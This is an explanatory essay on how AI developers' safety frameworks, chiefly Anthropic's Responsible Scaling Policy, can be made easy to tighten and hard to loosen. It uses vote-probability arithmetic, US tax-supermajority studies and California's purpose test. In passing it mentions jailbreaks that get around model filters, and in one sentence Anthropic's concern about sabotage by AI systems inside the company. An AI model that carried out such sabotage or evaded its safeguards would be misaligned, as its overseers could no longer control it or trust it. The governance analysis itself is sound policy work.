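# Amendment rules that make AI safety commitments easy to tighten and hard to loosen

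## AI safety frameworks and the rules for changing them

An AI safety framework is a document in which a developer of advanced AI models sets out how it will handle the most severe risks from them, such as help with building biological weapons or with large cyberattacks. Developers write their own frameworks and publish them under different names. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has a Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), OpenAI has a Preparedness Framework, and Google DeepMind has a Frontier Safety Framework. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models for dangerous abilities, lists twelve companies with a published framework in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025).

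Most frameworks pair capability thresholds with required safeguards. A capability threshold describes a level of model ability that calls for stronger safeguards. A required safeguard is a protection that the developer promises to have in place at that threshold, such as filters against misuse or security for the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model, which a thief could copy and run without any filters). METR found capability thresholds in nine of the twelve frameworks and a provision for updating the document in all twelve.

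Developers often use those provisions to revise their frameworks. In *Silent Revision*, Zhu (2026) gathered the public versions of the twelve frameworks and counted nine versions from Anthropic, five from xAI and four from Google DeepMind. The value of a published commitment therefore depends partly on how hard it is to change. A developer can make its commitments firmer without freezing them by adopting a rule that requires little process to strengthen a commitment and more to weaken it.

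### A threshold and its safeguards

The first row of the main table in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since 8 July 2026, sets a threshold for "non-novel" chemical and biological weapons (newly developed ones have their own row). A model reaches the threshold if it can "significantly help individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds" make or obtain, and then deploy, non-novel weapons with serious potential for catastrophic damage. Anthropic's example of a basic technical background is an undergraduate degree in science or engineering.

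For models at that level Anthropic promises to maintain or improve on its ASL-3 protections. ASL stands for AI Safety Level, a scale that Anthropic based loosely on the biosafety levels of laboratories. The protections include:

- classifier guards, which are filters that block dangerous content going into or coming out of the model, at least as robust as the first set Anthropic built;
- access controls for trusted users whom Anthropic exempts from those filters;
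- red-teaming (testers attack the safeguards to find holes), bug bounties and threat intelligence, all aimed at jailbreaks, the tricks by which users get around a model's restrictions;
- a number of security controls.

Anthropic says the measures will stay at least as robust over time, though their specifics may change. It does not guarantee the result, because attackers adapt.

The terms "Capability Threshold" and "Required Safeguards" come from the October 2024 version of Anthropic's RSP. Version 3.4 uses "mitigations" instead of "Required Safeguards".

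### Origins in if-then commitments

The practice of pairing AI capabilities with required safeguards goes back to 2023 and the idea of if-then commitments. Holden Karnofsky, who helped to develop the idea, explained it a year later in a primer for the Carnegie Endowment. Under an if-then commitment, if an AI model has capability X, the developer must have risk mitigations Y in place, and must delay deployment or development if it needs time to do so. His example was a model whose advice would give a malicious actor a substantial chance of producing and releasing a weapon of mass destruction. The developer should deploy such a model only if determined users would reliably fail to extract the advice, and should store it only if a terrorist group would be highly unlikely to obtain the weights.

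Karnofsky saw this form of commitment as a compromise between people who disagreed about when a capability would arrive. Those who thought it was imminent could expect real safeguards soon, while those who thought it was distant or impossible could expect to do little beyond testing. The two sides did not have to agree on timing, because the commitment set the response before anyone had a model with the capability.

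METR introduced the concept of a frontier safety policy in 2023, and Anthropic published its first Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) that September. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within a few months, according to Anthropic's announcement of RSP version 3.0 (2026). In May 2024 sixteen companies agreed at the AI Seoul Summit to publish such frameworks, and four more joined later. Under the Seoul text, which *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) quotes, companies are to set out thresholds at which severe risks, "unless adequately mitigated, would be deemed intolerable".

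Legislators then built on the voluntary documents. California's SB 53, in effect since January 2026, requires large developers to write, publish and comply with a framework. If they materially change it, they must publish a justification within thirty days. The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI also calls for a framework from its signatories.

The commitments themselves have changed. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still opened by describing a commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that keep risk below acceptable levels. The 2026 rewrite separated what Anthropic plans to do on its own from what it recommends for the whole industry.

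### Reaching a threshold, breaking a commitment, amending the text

A news story about a company's safety framework may concern any of three events, and Anthropic's policy has a separate procedure for each.

When a model reaches a threshold, the developer strengthens its safeguards as the framework requires, without amending the framework itself. Anthropic activated its ASL-3 safeguards for the relevant models in May 2025. The evidence in such cases is seldom clear. Anthropic reports that its models now pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low, but these tests are not enough to show that the risk is high. It has applied the safeguards as a precaution. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), several other developers also applied safeguards as a precaution in 2025 because they could not rule out that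 their new models had crossed a threshold.

A more recent case concerns Anthropic's threshold for automated research, which covers AI systems that dramatically speed up AI development. On 10 November 2026 the company stated in an amended prospectus that it had met this threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) notes that Anthropic based the determination on its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress, not on observations of current models. This required no amendment, because version 3.4 already covers a doubling of the pace of progress that the company expects as well as one that it observes. The same text sets out Anthropic's next steps, including comprehensive logs of all critical AI-development activity.

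When a developer breaks a commitment, the text also stays the same, but the developer's conduct falls short of it. Anthropic would be in breach, for example, if it released a model at the weapons threshold without classifier guards. Under version 3.4, staff can report suspected breaches anonymously or by name. The company must investigate, take corrective action where a report proves true, and promptly notify its Board of Directors if the breach involves a material safety risk. It may tell the public but is not required to. Outsiders have less information, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes external assessments of compliance as limited. It also cites a study that found uneven fulfilment of earlier voluntary commitments.

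In July 2026, Anthropic amended the definition of its automated-research threshold, four months before declaring the threshold met. The company had considered whether the threshold would count as crossed if overall AI progress were constant or slowing, yet still dramatically faster than it would be without advanced AI tools. Anthropic decided that this would not count, and revised the definition accordingly.

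Breaking a commitment and amending it are easy to confuse because a developer can sometimes choose between them. A company may have a model ready for release before its safeguards are. It can hold the model back, release it and break its commitment, or amend the commitment first and then release it. If it amends first, the public gets the same model with the same gaps in protection, but the company hasn't broken its commitment. A framework with strict thresholds still allows this if the procedure for changing them is lax.

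A commitment can also be loosened through interpretation, which no amendment procedure prevents. Somebody has to judge whether a model has reached a threshold written in ordinary words, and a lenient reading can have the same effect as loosening the threshold. At Anthropic, the Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO), the staff member in charge of implementing the policy, makes judgment calls on what the text means.

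### Amendment rules and entrenchment

An amendment rule is the procedure for changing a framework, a law or a treaty. It specifies who may propose a change, who must approve it, by what majority and after how much notice.

Entrenchment means making a rule harder to change than an ordinary decision of the same body. If a company's board settles most business by simple majority but needs three quarters of its members to alter the safety framework, it has entrenched the framework. Entrenchment often makes a rule harder to strengthen as well as harder to weaken. Under the United States Constitution, for example, adding a right takes the same supermajorities as deleting one.

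An asymmetric amendment rule, or one-way rule, requires more process or proof to loosen a commitment than to tighten it. Tightening makes the commitment require more of the party bound by it, and loosening makes it require less. Despite its name, a one-way rule still permits loosening, but makes it slower or gives someone else a say in it.

A hypothetical company requires misuse filters on any model that enables more than 20 in 100 novices to complete a harmless laboratory task, which its scientists chose because it resembles a step in weapons production. The company's safety officer can tighten the rule by signing a memo that lowers the number the same day. Loosening the rule by raising the number requires a board vote, a sixty-day wait after the proposal is published, and the consent of an outside body with no stake in the company's sales.

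Suppose the officer comes to think that the laboratory task is harder than the real one and lowers the threshold to 10. A model with which 15 novices in 100 succeed could have been released without filters the day before, but now it needs them. If the officer was mistaken, the company pays for unnecessary filters and has to go through the long procedure to raise the threshold back to 20.

Suppose 30 in 100 novices succeed with the company's model, the filters are two months late, and an executive proposes raising the threshold from 20 to 40. The executive may have a good argument, perhaps that the laboratory task is much easier than the real one. If a signature were enough to change the threshold, the company could start selling the model that week without filters. Under the one-way rule, the threshold stays at 20 while the board, the public and the outside body consider the argument, and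 the company cannot sell the model without filters in the meantime.

Raising a capability threshold loosens the policy, because safeguards start at the threshold and a higher one lets models become more capable before any safeguard applies. This is easy to misread, since raising a standard usually means making it stricter. Raising a required safeguard, such as the standard of security for model weights, does tighten the policy. A reader who learns that a company has "raised" something in its framework therefore has to find out whether it was a threshold or a safeguard.

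### Who decides on a relaxation

The design responds to a worry that the people who decide whether to relax a commitment may be the same people whose product launch the change would permit. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO) make the final decision on deployment plans in most cases. They also propose changes to the policy, which the Board approves after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT), a separate body of trustees.

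Anthropic acknowledges in version 3.4 that work on its safety goals can be "at cross-purposes with immediate competitive and commercial priorities". In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, calls commercial competition that drives a race to the bottom "very real", but he also argues that companies can raise one another's standards by example.

On 14 May 2025, Anthropic amended its policy so that ASL-3 security no longer had to withstand sophisticated insiders, meaning employees with the skill to steal a model. Until then, the policy had explicitly excluded only highly sophisticated insiders whom a state had compromised. Anthropic activated the ASL-3 safeguards the same month. It gave a substantive reason for the change, which was that the weapons threat it had in mind involves large numbers of people using an unguarded model, and a universal jailbreak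 is more likely to cause that than theft. This may well be right, but someone reading the changelog cannot tell whether Anthropic would have reached the same view if the standard had not been coming into use that month.

AI developers loosen their safety commitments often enough for amendment rules to matter. Zhu traced 306 material changes to existing commitments across seven developers and classed 230 of them (75 percent) as weakening the commitment, removing it, or moving it to a companion document or a non-binding section. The percentage excludes 173 new commitments. Language models did the first-pass coding and the reliability checks, and no second human coded the changes independently. Zhu draws no conclusion about the developers' motives.

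Developers also tighten their commitments, sometimes with very little process. In a blog post on 30 November 2026, Amodei announced that Anthropic would wait 14 days before using any new frontier model to improve future ones, as The Straits Times reported in *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*. In the same post, he recommended a wait of 60 to 90 days.

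## How a rule can be made easy to tighten and hard to loosen

A drafter can allow tightening by an officer's signature or an ordinary vote and put an obstacle in the way of loosening. There are six main obstacles, and a rule can combine several. They prevent different kinds of bad loosening, so the choice depends on which kind the drafter expects.

### Six instruments

A supermajority requirement raises the number of votes needed to relax a commitment. On a board of seven, a tightening might pass with four votes and a relaxation only with six. The economists James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock argued early on for such rules because a larger required majority makes it harder for one group to gain at another's expense but should not stop a policy that benefits everyone. Heckelman and Dougherty tested this argument in *Majority Rule versus Supermajority Rules* (2010). On a company board, though,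 all the directors may benefit from a relaxation while the people exposed to the risk have no vote.

An amendment rule can require a company to publish a proposed relaxation and then wait before it takes effect. This removes the reason to propose relaxations that only save time. If a company's safety filters are two months late, for example, a looser rule with a sixty-day wait would take effect at about the time the filters were ready, so an executive would gain almost nothing by proposing it. The wait also gives outsiders time to find errors in the company's argument for the change. But a company can get around the wait by filing proposals well before each launch, and publication achieves little if no reader has the power to object. California's SB 53 requires notice but no waiting period, since the developer can publish its justification after making the change.

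A rule can require consent from an outside person or body that does not share the developer's commercial interest in loosening it. The outsider can then veto a relaxation that every insider favours for the same bad reason. An outsider who relies on the developer for fees, information or reappointment may gradually come to share the insiders' views and veto very little. But a fully independent outsider gains nothing when a product ships and may take some of the blame if the product does harm, so it has a reason to refuse even sound relaxations.

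The burden of proof determines which side loses when the evidence is unclear. Evidence in this field is often unclear, as with Anthropic's quick tests of biological knowledge. If the burden falls on whoever wants to relax a rule, the stronger rule stands until the company shows that the weaker one is safe enough. The company can't loosen the rule merely because nothing bad has happened yet. This protection fails if the executives who want the change also judge whether they have proved their case. Safeguards can also limit the evidence, because a company that has always filtered its model has little record of what users would do without the filters.

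A flat ban on loosening a commitment prevents anyone from lobbying or arguing for an exception, but it also makes mistakes in the text permanent. A company that finds a mistake can only read the words loosely, ignore them or withdraw the whole document. Drafters can soften the ban with an escape clause that allows loosening under conditions set in advance, though the ban is then only as firm as those conditions.

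Under default tightening, a rule becomes stricter if nobody acts. The text includes a stricter standard and a date, and the standard takes effect on that date unless the board votes it down. The original 1987 text of the Montreal Protocol, the treaty on chemicals that damage the ozone layer, scheduled a cut in this way. Deadlock and crowded agendas normally leave the current rule in place, but here they let the stricter one take effect. This arrangement fails if postponing the date becomes routine. A standard written years ahead may also suit the technology badly by the time it takes effect.

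### The arithmetic of a seven-member board

A simple model shows the effect of requiring more votes to relax a rule. Seven directors each study a proposed relaxation and vote independently. Call a relaxation warranted if a well-informed person with no stake in it would approve. Suppose, for illustration, that each director judges correctly 70% of the time, backing a warranted relaxation with probability 0.7 and an unwarranted one with probability 0.3.

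The probability that a proposal passes is the sum of the probabilities of every vote count that meets the threshold. If six of seven votes are required, an unwarranted proposal passes with either six or seven votes in favour, so its probability of passing is 7 × 0.3⁶ × 0.7 + 0.3⁷ ≈ 0.0038, or about 0.4 percent. The same method gives the other entries.

| Votes needed | Unwarranted relaxation passes | Unwarranted passes at least once in eight attempts | Warranted relaxation passes |
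|---|---|---|---|
| 4 of 7 | 12.6% | 66% | 87% |
| 5 of 7 | 2.9% | 21% | 65% |
| 6 of 7 | 0.4% | 3% | 33% |
| 7 of 7 | 0.02% | 0.2% | 8% |

Requiring six votes instead of a simple majority of four makes an unwarranted relaxation about 33 times less likely to pass. It also means the board rejects two in three warranted relaxations, up from about one in eight.

The column for eight attempts matters because commitments face repeated pressure over a few years. Anthropic has published nine versions, which means eight rounds of revision, though nothing suggests that each revision loosened the commitments without good reason. A simple majority rejects a bad proposal 87.4 percent of the time on a single vote, but the chance of rejecting it eight times in a row is 0.874⁸, or 34 percent. The proposal therefore has a 66 percent chance of passing at least once.

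Repetition also helps good proposals. If six votes are needed, a warranted relaxation that is proposed up to five times has an 86 percent chance of eventually passing, so the supermajority is more likely to delay it than to block it. This assumes that the directors judge the proposal afresh each time. In practice, a director who has refused once will probably refuse again unless the facts or the argument have changed, which would make the true figure lower. The 66 percent for bad proposals would be lower for the same reason.

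In the model, a burden of proof changes how the directors vote but not how many votes are required. If it makes them more sceptical of every relaxation, each director's probability of voting for an unwarranted one might fall from 0.3 to 0.2, and for a warranted one from 0.7 to 0.6. A simple majority would then pass 3.3 percent of unwarranted relaxations and 71 percent of warranted ones. A five-vote requirement achieves similar results without any change in the directors' attitudes.

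Under default tightening, a rule tightens on schedule unless the board votes to cancel the change. Suppose that cancelling takes six of seven votes, and that each director independently votes to cancel a sound tightening with probability 0.3 and a mistaken one with probability 0.7. The sound tightening then takes effect 99.6 percent of the time and the mistaken one 67 percent of the time, so a company that uses this method should expect to live with some bad rules.

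### Directors who share an interest

All of these figures depend on the directors judging independently, and a company's directors may not. They may all own its shares, and they see the same forecast of what a late launch will cost. If each director still has a 0.3 probability of backing an unwarranted relaxation, but all seven always vote the same way, the relaxation passes 30 percent of the time whether the rule requires four votes, six or seven. Over eight attempts, the probability that it passes at least once is 94 percent.

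In a milder and probably more realistic case, the directors vote as a bloc half the time and independently the other half. An unwarranted relaxation then passes 21 percent of the time if four votes are needed and 15 percent if six are. Requiring the two extra votes, which made a large difference when the directors always voted independently, now reduces the risk by less than a third.

Another option is to keep the four-vote requirement and add the consent of one outside body. Like each director, this body approves unwarranted relaxations with probability 0.3 and warranted ones with probability 0.7, but it decides independently of the board. With the half-bloc board, this arrangement lets through 6 percent of unwarranted relaxations and 55 percent of warranted ones. Requiring six votes without outside consent lets through 15 percent and 51 percent, so outside consent does better on both counts.

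Outside consent has no such clear advantage when the directors really are independent. Four votes plus an outsider would then pass 3.8 percent of unwarranted relaxations and 61 percent of warranted ones, while six votes alone would pass 0.4 percent and 33 percent. The case for an outsider therefore depends on how much the insiders share an interest, which is hard to measure from outside a company. That case also disappears if the outsider comes to share the interest.

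### Supermajorities for raising taxes in American states

Some American states have tried supermajorities that apply in one direction only. Soomi Lee (2019), a scholar of public finance, lists 16 states whose constitutions require a supermajority of legislators to raise taxes. The requirement ranges from three fifths in Delaware to three quarters in Oklahoma. Arkansas adopted its rule in 1934, and the others followed between 1970 and 2000. These rules restrain the legislature, so a tax increase counts as a loosening. Louisiana also requires three quarters of its legislators to repeal a tax exemption, which can make a tax break very hard to withdraw.

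Comparing states with and without a supermajority requirement for tax increases gives a poor estimate of its effect, because states choose whether to adopt it. The Center on Budget and Policy Priorities, a think tank that opposes these rules, makes such a comparison in *Six Reasons Why Supermajority Requirements to Raise Taxes Are a Bad Idea*. Since 1980, average taxes have ranged from 9.7 to 10.8 percent of personal income in the seven strictest states and from 9.7 to 10.9 percent in states without a broad requirement. This could mean that the requirement does nothing, or that states inclined to high taxes adopted it and it then held them down to the average.

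In Knight's model (*Supermajority voting requirements for tax increases*, 2000), a legislature under a pro-tax party adopts a supermajority requirement to limit that party's control of the agenda. This makes pro-tax states more likely to adopt the requirement, so a simple comparison of states with and without it understates its effect.

Knight, writing in the *Journal of Public Economics*, first corrected for this with state fixed effects, which compare each state with itself over time and so remove the effect of any attitude to taxation that stays constant. He then used the difficulty of amending each state's constitution as an instrument, meaning a factor assumed to affect a state's taxes only by affecting whether it adopts the rule. A state whose constitution is easy to amend is more likely to adopt the rule, whatever its residents think about tax. The assumption is open to doubt, because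 such a state may also adopt other tax limits.

Knight concluded that the requirements had significantly reduced taxes. According to the Mackinac Center, a free-market think tank in Michigan, he estimated that tax burdens were 8 to 23 percent lower in states with the requirements than in states without them.

Later work has been less favourable to the rule. Soomi Lee's *The Effect of Supermajority Vote Requirements for Tax Increase in California* (2014) compares California with a weighted mix of other states that stands in for California without the rule (a synthetic control). From 1979 to 2008, the requirement lowered California's non-property taxes by an average of $1.44 per $100 of personal income, or 21 percent of the total tax burden. The effect was immediate but then weakened.

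Lee (2021), in *Do States Circumvent Constitutional Supermajority Voting Requirements to Raise Taxes?*, found the same fading across 47 states between 1960 and 2008. Tax burdens fell for about 12 years after states adopted a supermajority rule for raising taxes, then slowly returned to their earlier level. Supporters and critics of the rule had both suspected that legislatures were getting around it by charging fees, which need no supermajority. Lee reports that fee increases do not explain the decay. Reliance on fees rose in all the states, with or without the rule.

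Lee also found that from 2013 to 2015, states with the rule proposed an average of 4.8 bills that would raise revenue, compared with 7.1 in other states. She treats this difference as only suggestive. If the rule caused it, the seven-member model is incomplete, because it fixes the number of attempts at eight even though a high requirement might also discourage people from trying.

*Revisiting the effect of supermajority requirements on fiscal outcomes* (Hankins 2022) is the most serious challenge to Knight's conclusion. A fixed-effects comparison is sound only if spending and taxes in adopting states would, without the rule, have followed the same trends as in other states (the common trends assumption). Hankins found that this assumption failed in data for 1960 to 2008. The usual fixed-effects models showed lower spending and taxes after adoption, but when he matched adopting states with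 comparable ones, he found no robust effect on either.

Some studies find that supermajority rules affect particular kinds of policy even where total spending and revenue barely change. Heckelman and Dougherty found that, across all fifty states from 1970 to 2008, larger majority requirements were associated with lower taxes on narrow groups but were unrelated to broad taxes. Bradbury and Johnson, in *Do Supermajority Rules Limit or Enhance Majority Tyranny?*, found little effect on general spending and revenue from 1960 to 1997 but lower welfare transfers. Both results fit Buchanan and Tullock's argument that a supermajority requirement mainly blocks measures that take from some people to benefit others.

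A supermajority rule can even have the opposite of its intended effect, because someone has to win the extra votes, often with spending in the extra members' districts. In Dongwon Lee's model, in *Supermajority Rule in Bicameral Legislatures*, a coalition holding a share α of the votes pays that share of the cost of each local project. Moving from one half to two thirds raises each project's cost to the coalition by a third, so its members want smaller projects. But the coalition must also include a third more districts. If demand for projects responds weakly to cost, with an elasticity of −0.4 (he cites estimates between −0.3 and −0.5), each project shrinks by about 11 percent and total spending rises by about 19 percent. His data from 49 states suggest that this tendency is stronger where each senator's district contains more House districts. On a company board, a director could similarly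 agree to a weaker safeguard in exchange for money for a favoured research team.

The tax evidence is only modestly encouraging for a company. Knight found that supermajority rules reduced taxes, but later studies suggest that the effect fades or may not exist. These rules are also likely to work better in a legislature than in a boardroom, because a legislature usually has an opposition party with its own reasons to vote no. A company whose directors share an interest should therefore expect a smaller effect than the tax studies found.

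### Rules that may only become looser

A one-way rule can also allow only loosening. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *Part III* of a series on flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, discuss rules for AI chips that could only become more permissive. The guarantees would rely on a security processor attached to each chip, which could verify or restrict what the chip computes. The rules would reach the chip as firmware updates (changes to its built-in software).

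In Aarne and Petrie's basic design, a small group of major states would all have to sign each update, which makes rules hard both to tighten and to loosen. They point out that a new restriction has to wait for the most risk-tolerant state to accept it. If only relaxations required unanimity, a relaxation would have to wait for the most cautious state, and new restrictions could be adopted more easily.

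The design also tightens restrictions by default. Each update would expire, perhaps after three months, and a chip without a new one would lock down or fall back to a stricter baseline ruleset, so if the states could not agree on an update, the chips would become more restricted. One state could exploit this by refusing to sign until the others met its demands, so Aarne and Petrie would let some fraction of the group, such as a majority, extend the current rules.

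Their ratchet makes new restrictions hard to add. The easiest way to build it is to make updates voluntary, because owners would then install only the ones that gave them more options. Owners would no longer have to fear that a later update might impose abusive demands, such as making their chips send reports to someone.

Aarne and Petrie think it is usually better to start with permissive rules and add restrictions if evidence confirms a danger. They can imagine starting with strict rules after a major incident that convinces governments the risks are real but leaves their extent very uncertain. Governments might then ban all computing jobs above a moderate size and gradually exempt types of work they know to be safe. New chips might go first to data centres that only run approved models, while frontier research stayed paused.

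The two ratchets guard against abuse by different parties. A company that writes its own safety framework is also bound by it, so it is most likely to abuse its amending power by relaxing the rules to suit its launch schedule. With the chips, powerful states would write rules for other people's hardware, and owners have reason to fear a restriction aimed at them. A drafter has to decide which abuse is the greater worry before choosing whether to make tightening or loosening hard.

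The permissive ratchet has its own weaknesses. If updates are optional, nobody can force owners to fix a security flaw in the original firmware. Better algorithms may also make computing jobs below the original size limit dangerous, and under this ratchet nobody could lower the limit to cover them.

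## How to tell a tightening from a loosening

Under a one-way rule, somebody has to classify each proposed change as a tightening or a loosening before anyone knows which procedure applies. This is easy when a commitment depends on a single number. Microsoft used to promise to discuss every six months how to improve its framework, and in February 2026 it changed this to at least every twelve months. The new promise is plainly weaker, although Zhu records that Microsoft mentioned only "adjusting the update cadence" in its changelog.

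A change to a single numerical limit is easy to classify by comparing what the old and new rules allow. The change is a tightening if the new rule allows only things the old one already allowed, and a loosening if the new rule allows all of those things and more. Every change to a single limit is one or the other. When the hypothetical company lowers its threshold for misuse filters from 20 novices in 100 to 10, it tightens the rule, because every release that complies with the new threshold would also have complied with the old one.

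Suppose the rule also requires the filters to stop 99 of every 100 attacks. The company lowers the threshold from 20 to 10 and, in the same amendment, lowers the filter standard from 99 to 90. If 15 novices succeed with a model, it now needs filters, but if 30 succeed, the company can release it with weaker filters than before. Each version of the rule allows a release that the other forbids, so the amendment is neither a pure tightening nor a pure loosening.

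Real frameworks have many more parts than this. Zhu lists six ways in which a developer can make the same commitment bind differently: it can change the scope, the threshold or trigger, the actor responsible, the strength of the obligation, how much it discloses, or the consequence that follows. Some of these are easy to overlook. In March 2025 Meta replaced its framework with a new file under the same version number and deleted the words "match or" from the statement of scope. Models that merely match the best existing ones then fell outside the framework, though no threshold had moved. (A regulator can do something similar to an appliance standard by redefining a class of products.)

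A developer can also change what counts as evidence, and a single edit can tighten a commitment in one respect while loosening it in another. The version 2.0 changelog entry in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) describes a move away from prespecified evaluations. Anthropic instead had to make an affirmative case that a model was far enough from a threshold. This was stricter because it put the burden of proof on the company, but it also removed a fixed test that outsiders could have checked.

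### Three tests

Under an item-by-item test, the classifier matches every old commitment with its successor and calls the revision a loosening if any commitment has become weaker. Better paperwork can't offset a weaker threshold. But weakening a commitment to fix a mistake gets the same label as weakening it under commercial pressure. Matching also becomes difficult when a company reorganises the whole document.

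Under a net test, the classifier calls a revision a loosening only if overall protection falls. This lets a company exchange a safeguard that does little for one that does more, but it requires a common scale for measuring protection. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) built something close to one in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, which scored twelve frameworks against 65 weighted criteria drawn from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores ran from 8 percent for Cohere to 34 percent for Anthropic. A classifier could compare a framework's scores before and after a revision, but someone would have to choose the weights.

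Whether the two-number amendment is a tightening or a loosening depends on how much harm a successful attempt on each model does. Suppose 15 novices in 100 succeed with the weaker of two models and 30 in 100 with the stronger one, and attackers make 1,000 attempts against each. Under the old rule, the weaker model has no filters, so all 1,000 attempts get through, while 10 get through on the stronger model. Under the new rule, 100 get through on each. The total falls from 1,010 to 200, but the amendment still increases total harm if a successful attempt on the stronger model does more than ten times as much harm as one on the weaker model. Nobody has measured that ratio for real models, so whoever chooses a value for it decides whether the amendment counts as a tightening.

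Counting commitments without weighing them can mislead. Zhu found that Meta's 2026 revision added 57 commitments, strengthened 13, and weakened, removed or relocated 11. By count, that is a clear tightening, but the revision also changed Meta's response to a high-risk model from "Do not release" to "Deploy with mitigations". Zhu coded this change as a weakening with elements of both strengthening and weakening. The earlier text already provided for measures to reduce the risk, and the new text requires strong evidence that those measures withstand attack.

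A purpose test permits a change if it furthers the aim of the original commitment, without measuring the commitment's strength. Whoever applies the test must identify that aim and judge whether the change serves it. California has used this test for decades to limit how its legislature may amend laws that voters passed directly.

### The purpose test in California

The California constitution bars the legislature from amending a voter initiative without voter approval, unless the initiative permits it. Many initiatives do. According to Capitol Weekly's *Vote requirements for the Legislature to amend voter-approved ballot measures*, they most commonly require a two-thirds vote of the legislature, and the amendment must be consistent with the measure's purposes or further them.

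Proposition 24, the privacy law that voters passed in 2020, lets legislators amend it by a simple majority with the governor's signature, rather than a supermajority. Section 25, which California Globe quotes, says an amendment must be "consistent with and further the purpose and intent of this act". The campaign's *Summary by Section* called this "a one-way ratchet", meaning that legislators could strengthen the law's privacy protections but not weaken them. The clause is less exact than that because it contains no measure of privacy. It refers instead to the purposes in Section 3, which California Globe calls extensive, and a long statement of purposes gives both sides of a dispute something to cite.

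The leading case is the California Supreme Court's *Amwest Surety Ins. Co. v. Wilson* (1995). In 1988 California voters passed Proposition 103, which cut many insurance rates to at least 20 percent below their level a year earlier and required a state commissioner to approve later increases. The legislature could amend it by a two-thirds vote, but only to further its purposes. In 1990 both houses voted unanimously to exempt surety insurance, a guarantee that someone will meet an obligation, from both the cut and the approval requirement. The court struck down the exemption because it did not further the initiative's purposes. The exemption changed the scope of the law, and the two-thirds requirement did not prevent it.

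The parties also disagreed about who should judge whether the test was met. The insurer wanted the court to defer to the legislature, while the group that had drafted the initiative wanted the court to decide for itself. The court presumed that the legislature had acted within its powers but still checked whether the exemption could reasonably count as furthering the initiative. It reasoned that without effective review, people who draft initiatives would stop giving the legislature any power to amend them, and then nobody could correct even a drafting error without another vote. The same reasoning applies to a developer, which can safely allow a quick procedure for tightenings only if it trusts whoever decides what counts as a tightening.

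A purpose test protects the original aim whether or not the aim was a good one. In 1924 the same court upheld the legislature's amendments to an initiative that barred certain immigrants from owning land. The amendments extended the ban to using and cultivating land, which furthered the law's purpose.

Purposes also become harder to identify as amendments accumulate. California's Political Reform Act, a 1974 initiative on campaign finance and government ethics, has a clause of this kind. The legislature has used it more than 200 times, and voters have amended the act through three later initiatives. SCOCAblog's *The Blattner doctrine* describes the result as "a maze of underlying purposes" and finds no definitive case law on how courts should resolve it. Anthropic's policy has had nine versions in under three years and could develop the same problem faster.

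### Four changes to Anthropic's policy

Anthropic's changelog gives reasons for most of its amendments, so the tests can be tried on real wording. The table applies them to four changes that a reasonable person could call either a tightening or a loosening.

| Change | Item by item | Net | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomous-replication threshold becomes a checkpoint (v2.0, October 2024) | Loosening | Unclear, because the same version added a threshold for AI research | Depends on whether the old trigger was set too low |
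| ASL-3 security no longer covers sophisticated insiders (v2.2, May 2025) | Loosening | Loosening, possibly slight | Fails unless the effort saved goes into better protection |
| Automated-research threshold reworded (v3.1 and v3.4, April and July 2026) | Loosening in v3.4 | Probably a slight loosening | Passes on Anthropic's account of the aim |
| Lists of controls give way to outcome standards (v2.0) | Loosening | Depends on who judges the outcome | Passes if the outcome standard is as demanding as the list |

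Autonomous replication is a model's ability to copy itself and keep itself running without human help. Under the first version of the policy, early signs of this ability triggered ASL-3 safeguards. Since version 2.0, they have prompted only further evaluation and faster preparation of stronger safeguards. Anthropic said it had set the original threshold while still working out what the threats were, and no longer thought abilities at that level called for ASL-3.

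A commenter on Anthropic's forum post announcing version 2.0 saw this as a downgrade because the company now promised to look more closely but did not commit to any particular action. The commenter also considered the new trigger, the ability to do AI research, far more dangerous than the old one. The commenter further claimed that the old policy had fixed its tests in advance and that the chief executive could now clear a model on his own judgment. Another reader replied that the old policy had not fully specified any test, and that the chief executive could only approve or reject a case that staff had already made. The commenter withdrew both claims but still thought the old triggers were more objective, citing one that applied when a model passed at least half of a set of tasks. Even with both texts available, these two careful readers needed several exchanges to agree on what had changed.

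The exclusion of sophisticated insiders looks simpler because it changed only the scope of the security standard. Anthropic argued that jailbreaks are a likelier route to mass misuse than theft, and that few employees could steal a model. It also said its worry about automated research was sabotage by AI systems inside the company, which does not depend on theft. The counterargument is that one successful theft is enough, because the stolen copy has no filters and nobody can recall it. Anthropic may well be right about the size of the risk, but the change would still be a loosening. It also fails a strict purpose test, because removing a precaution of little value does not further the commitment's aim, even if it may not harm it.

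The rewording of the automated-research threshold is hard to follow without numbers. In Anthropic's example, the effective scale of AI development (computing power multiplied by gains from better algorithms) normally grows 9-fold in a year. Doubling that pace would fit two years' growth into one, making it 81-fold. Suppose growth would have slowed to 3-fold a year without AI tools, but the tools keep it at 9-fold. The tools have then doubled the pace, because two years of 3-fold growth also make 9-fold. This does not meet the threshold in version 3.4, because overall progress is no faster than before.

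Anthropic's reason for the change is that the threshold should mark the start of runaway self-improvement, and a steady trend may stay steady. But the new wording excludes a situation the old wording might have covered, so safeguards could start later. Anthropic declared the threshold met four months after the change, so the new wording can have delayed the declaration by four months at most. Outsiders cannot tell whether the old wording would have led to an earlier declaration.

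Version 3.1 had already reworded the same threshold. Anthropic called that version's changes "mostly clarificatory" but acknowledged some substantive changes to the threshold. Zhu traced the whole revision and found that 56 of 61 commitments stayed the same, four became weaker, none became stronger and one was new.

The last case concerns how a policy describes safeguards. In version 2.0, Anthropic replaced detailed lists of ASL-3 safeguards with overall standards so it could adapt the measures as it learned more. It also dropped testing details, such as spending 1 percent of a model's computing budget on drawing out its abilities, because specific methods go out of date. In the current version, it calls lists of controls for future models "overly rigid".

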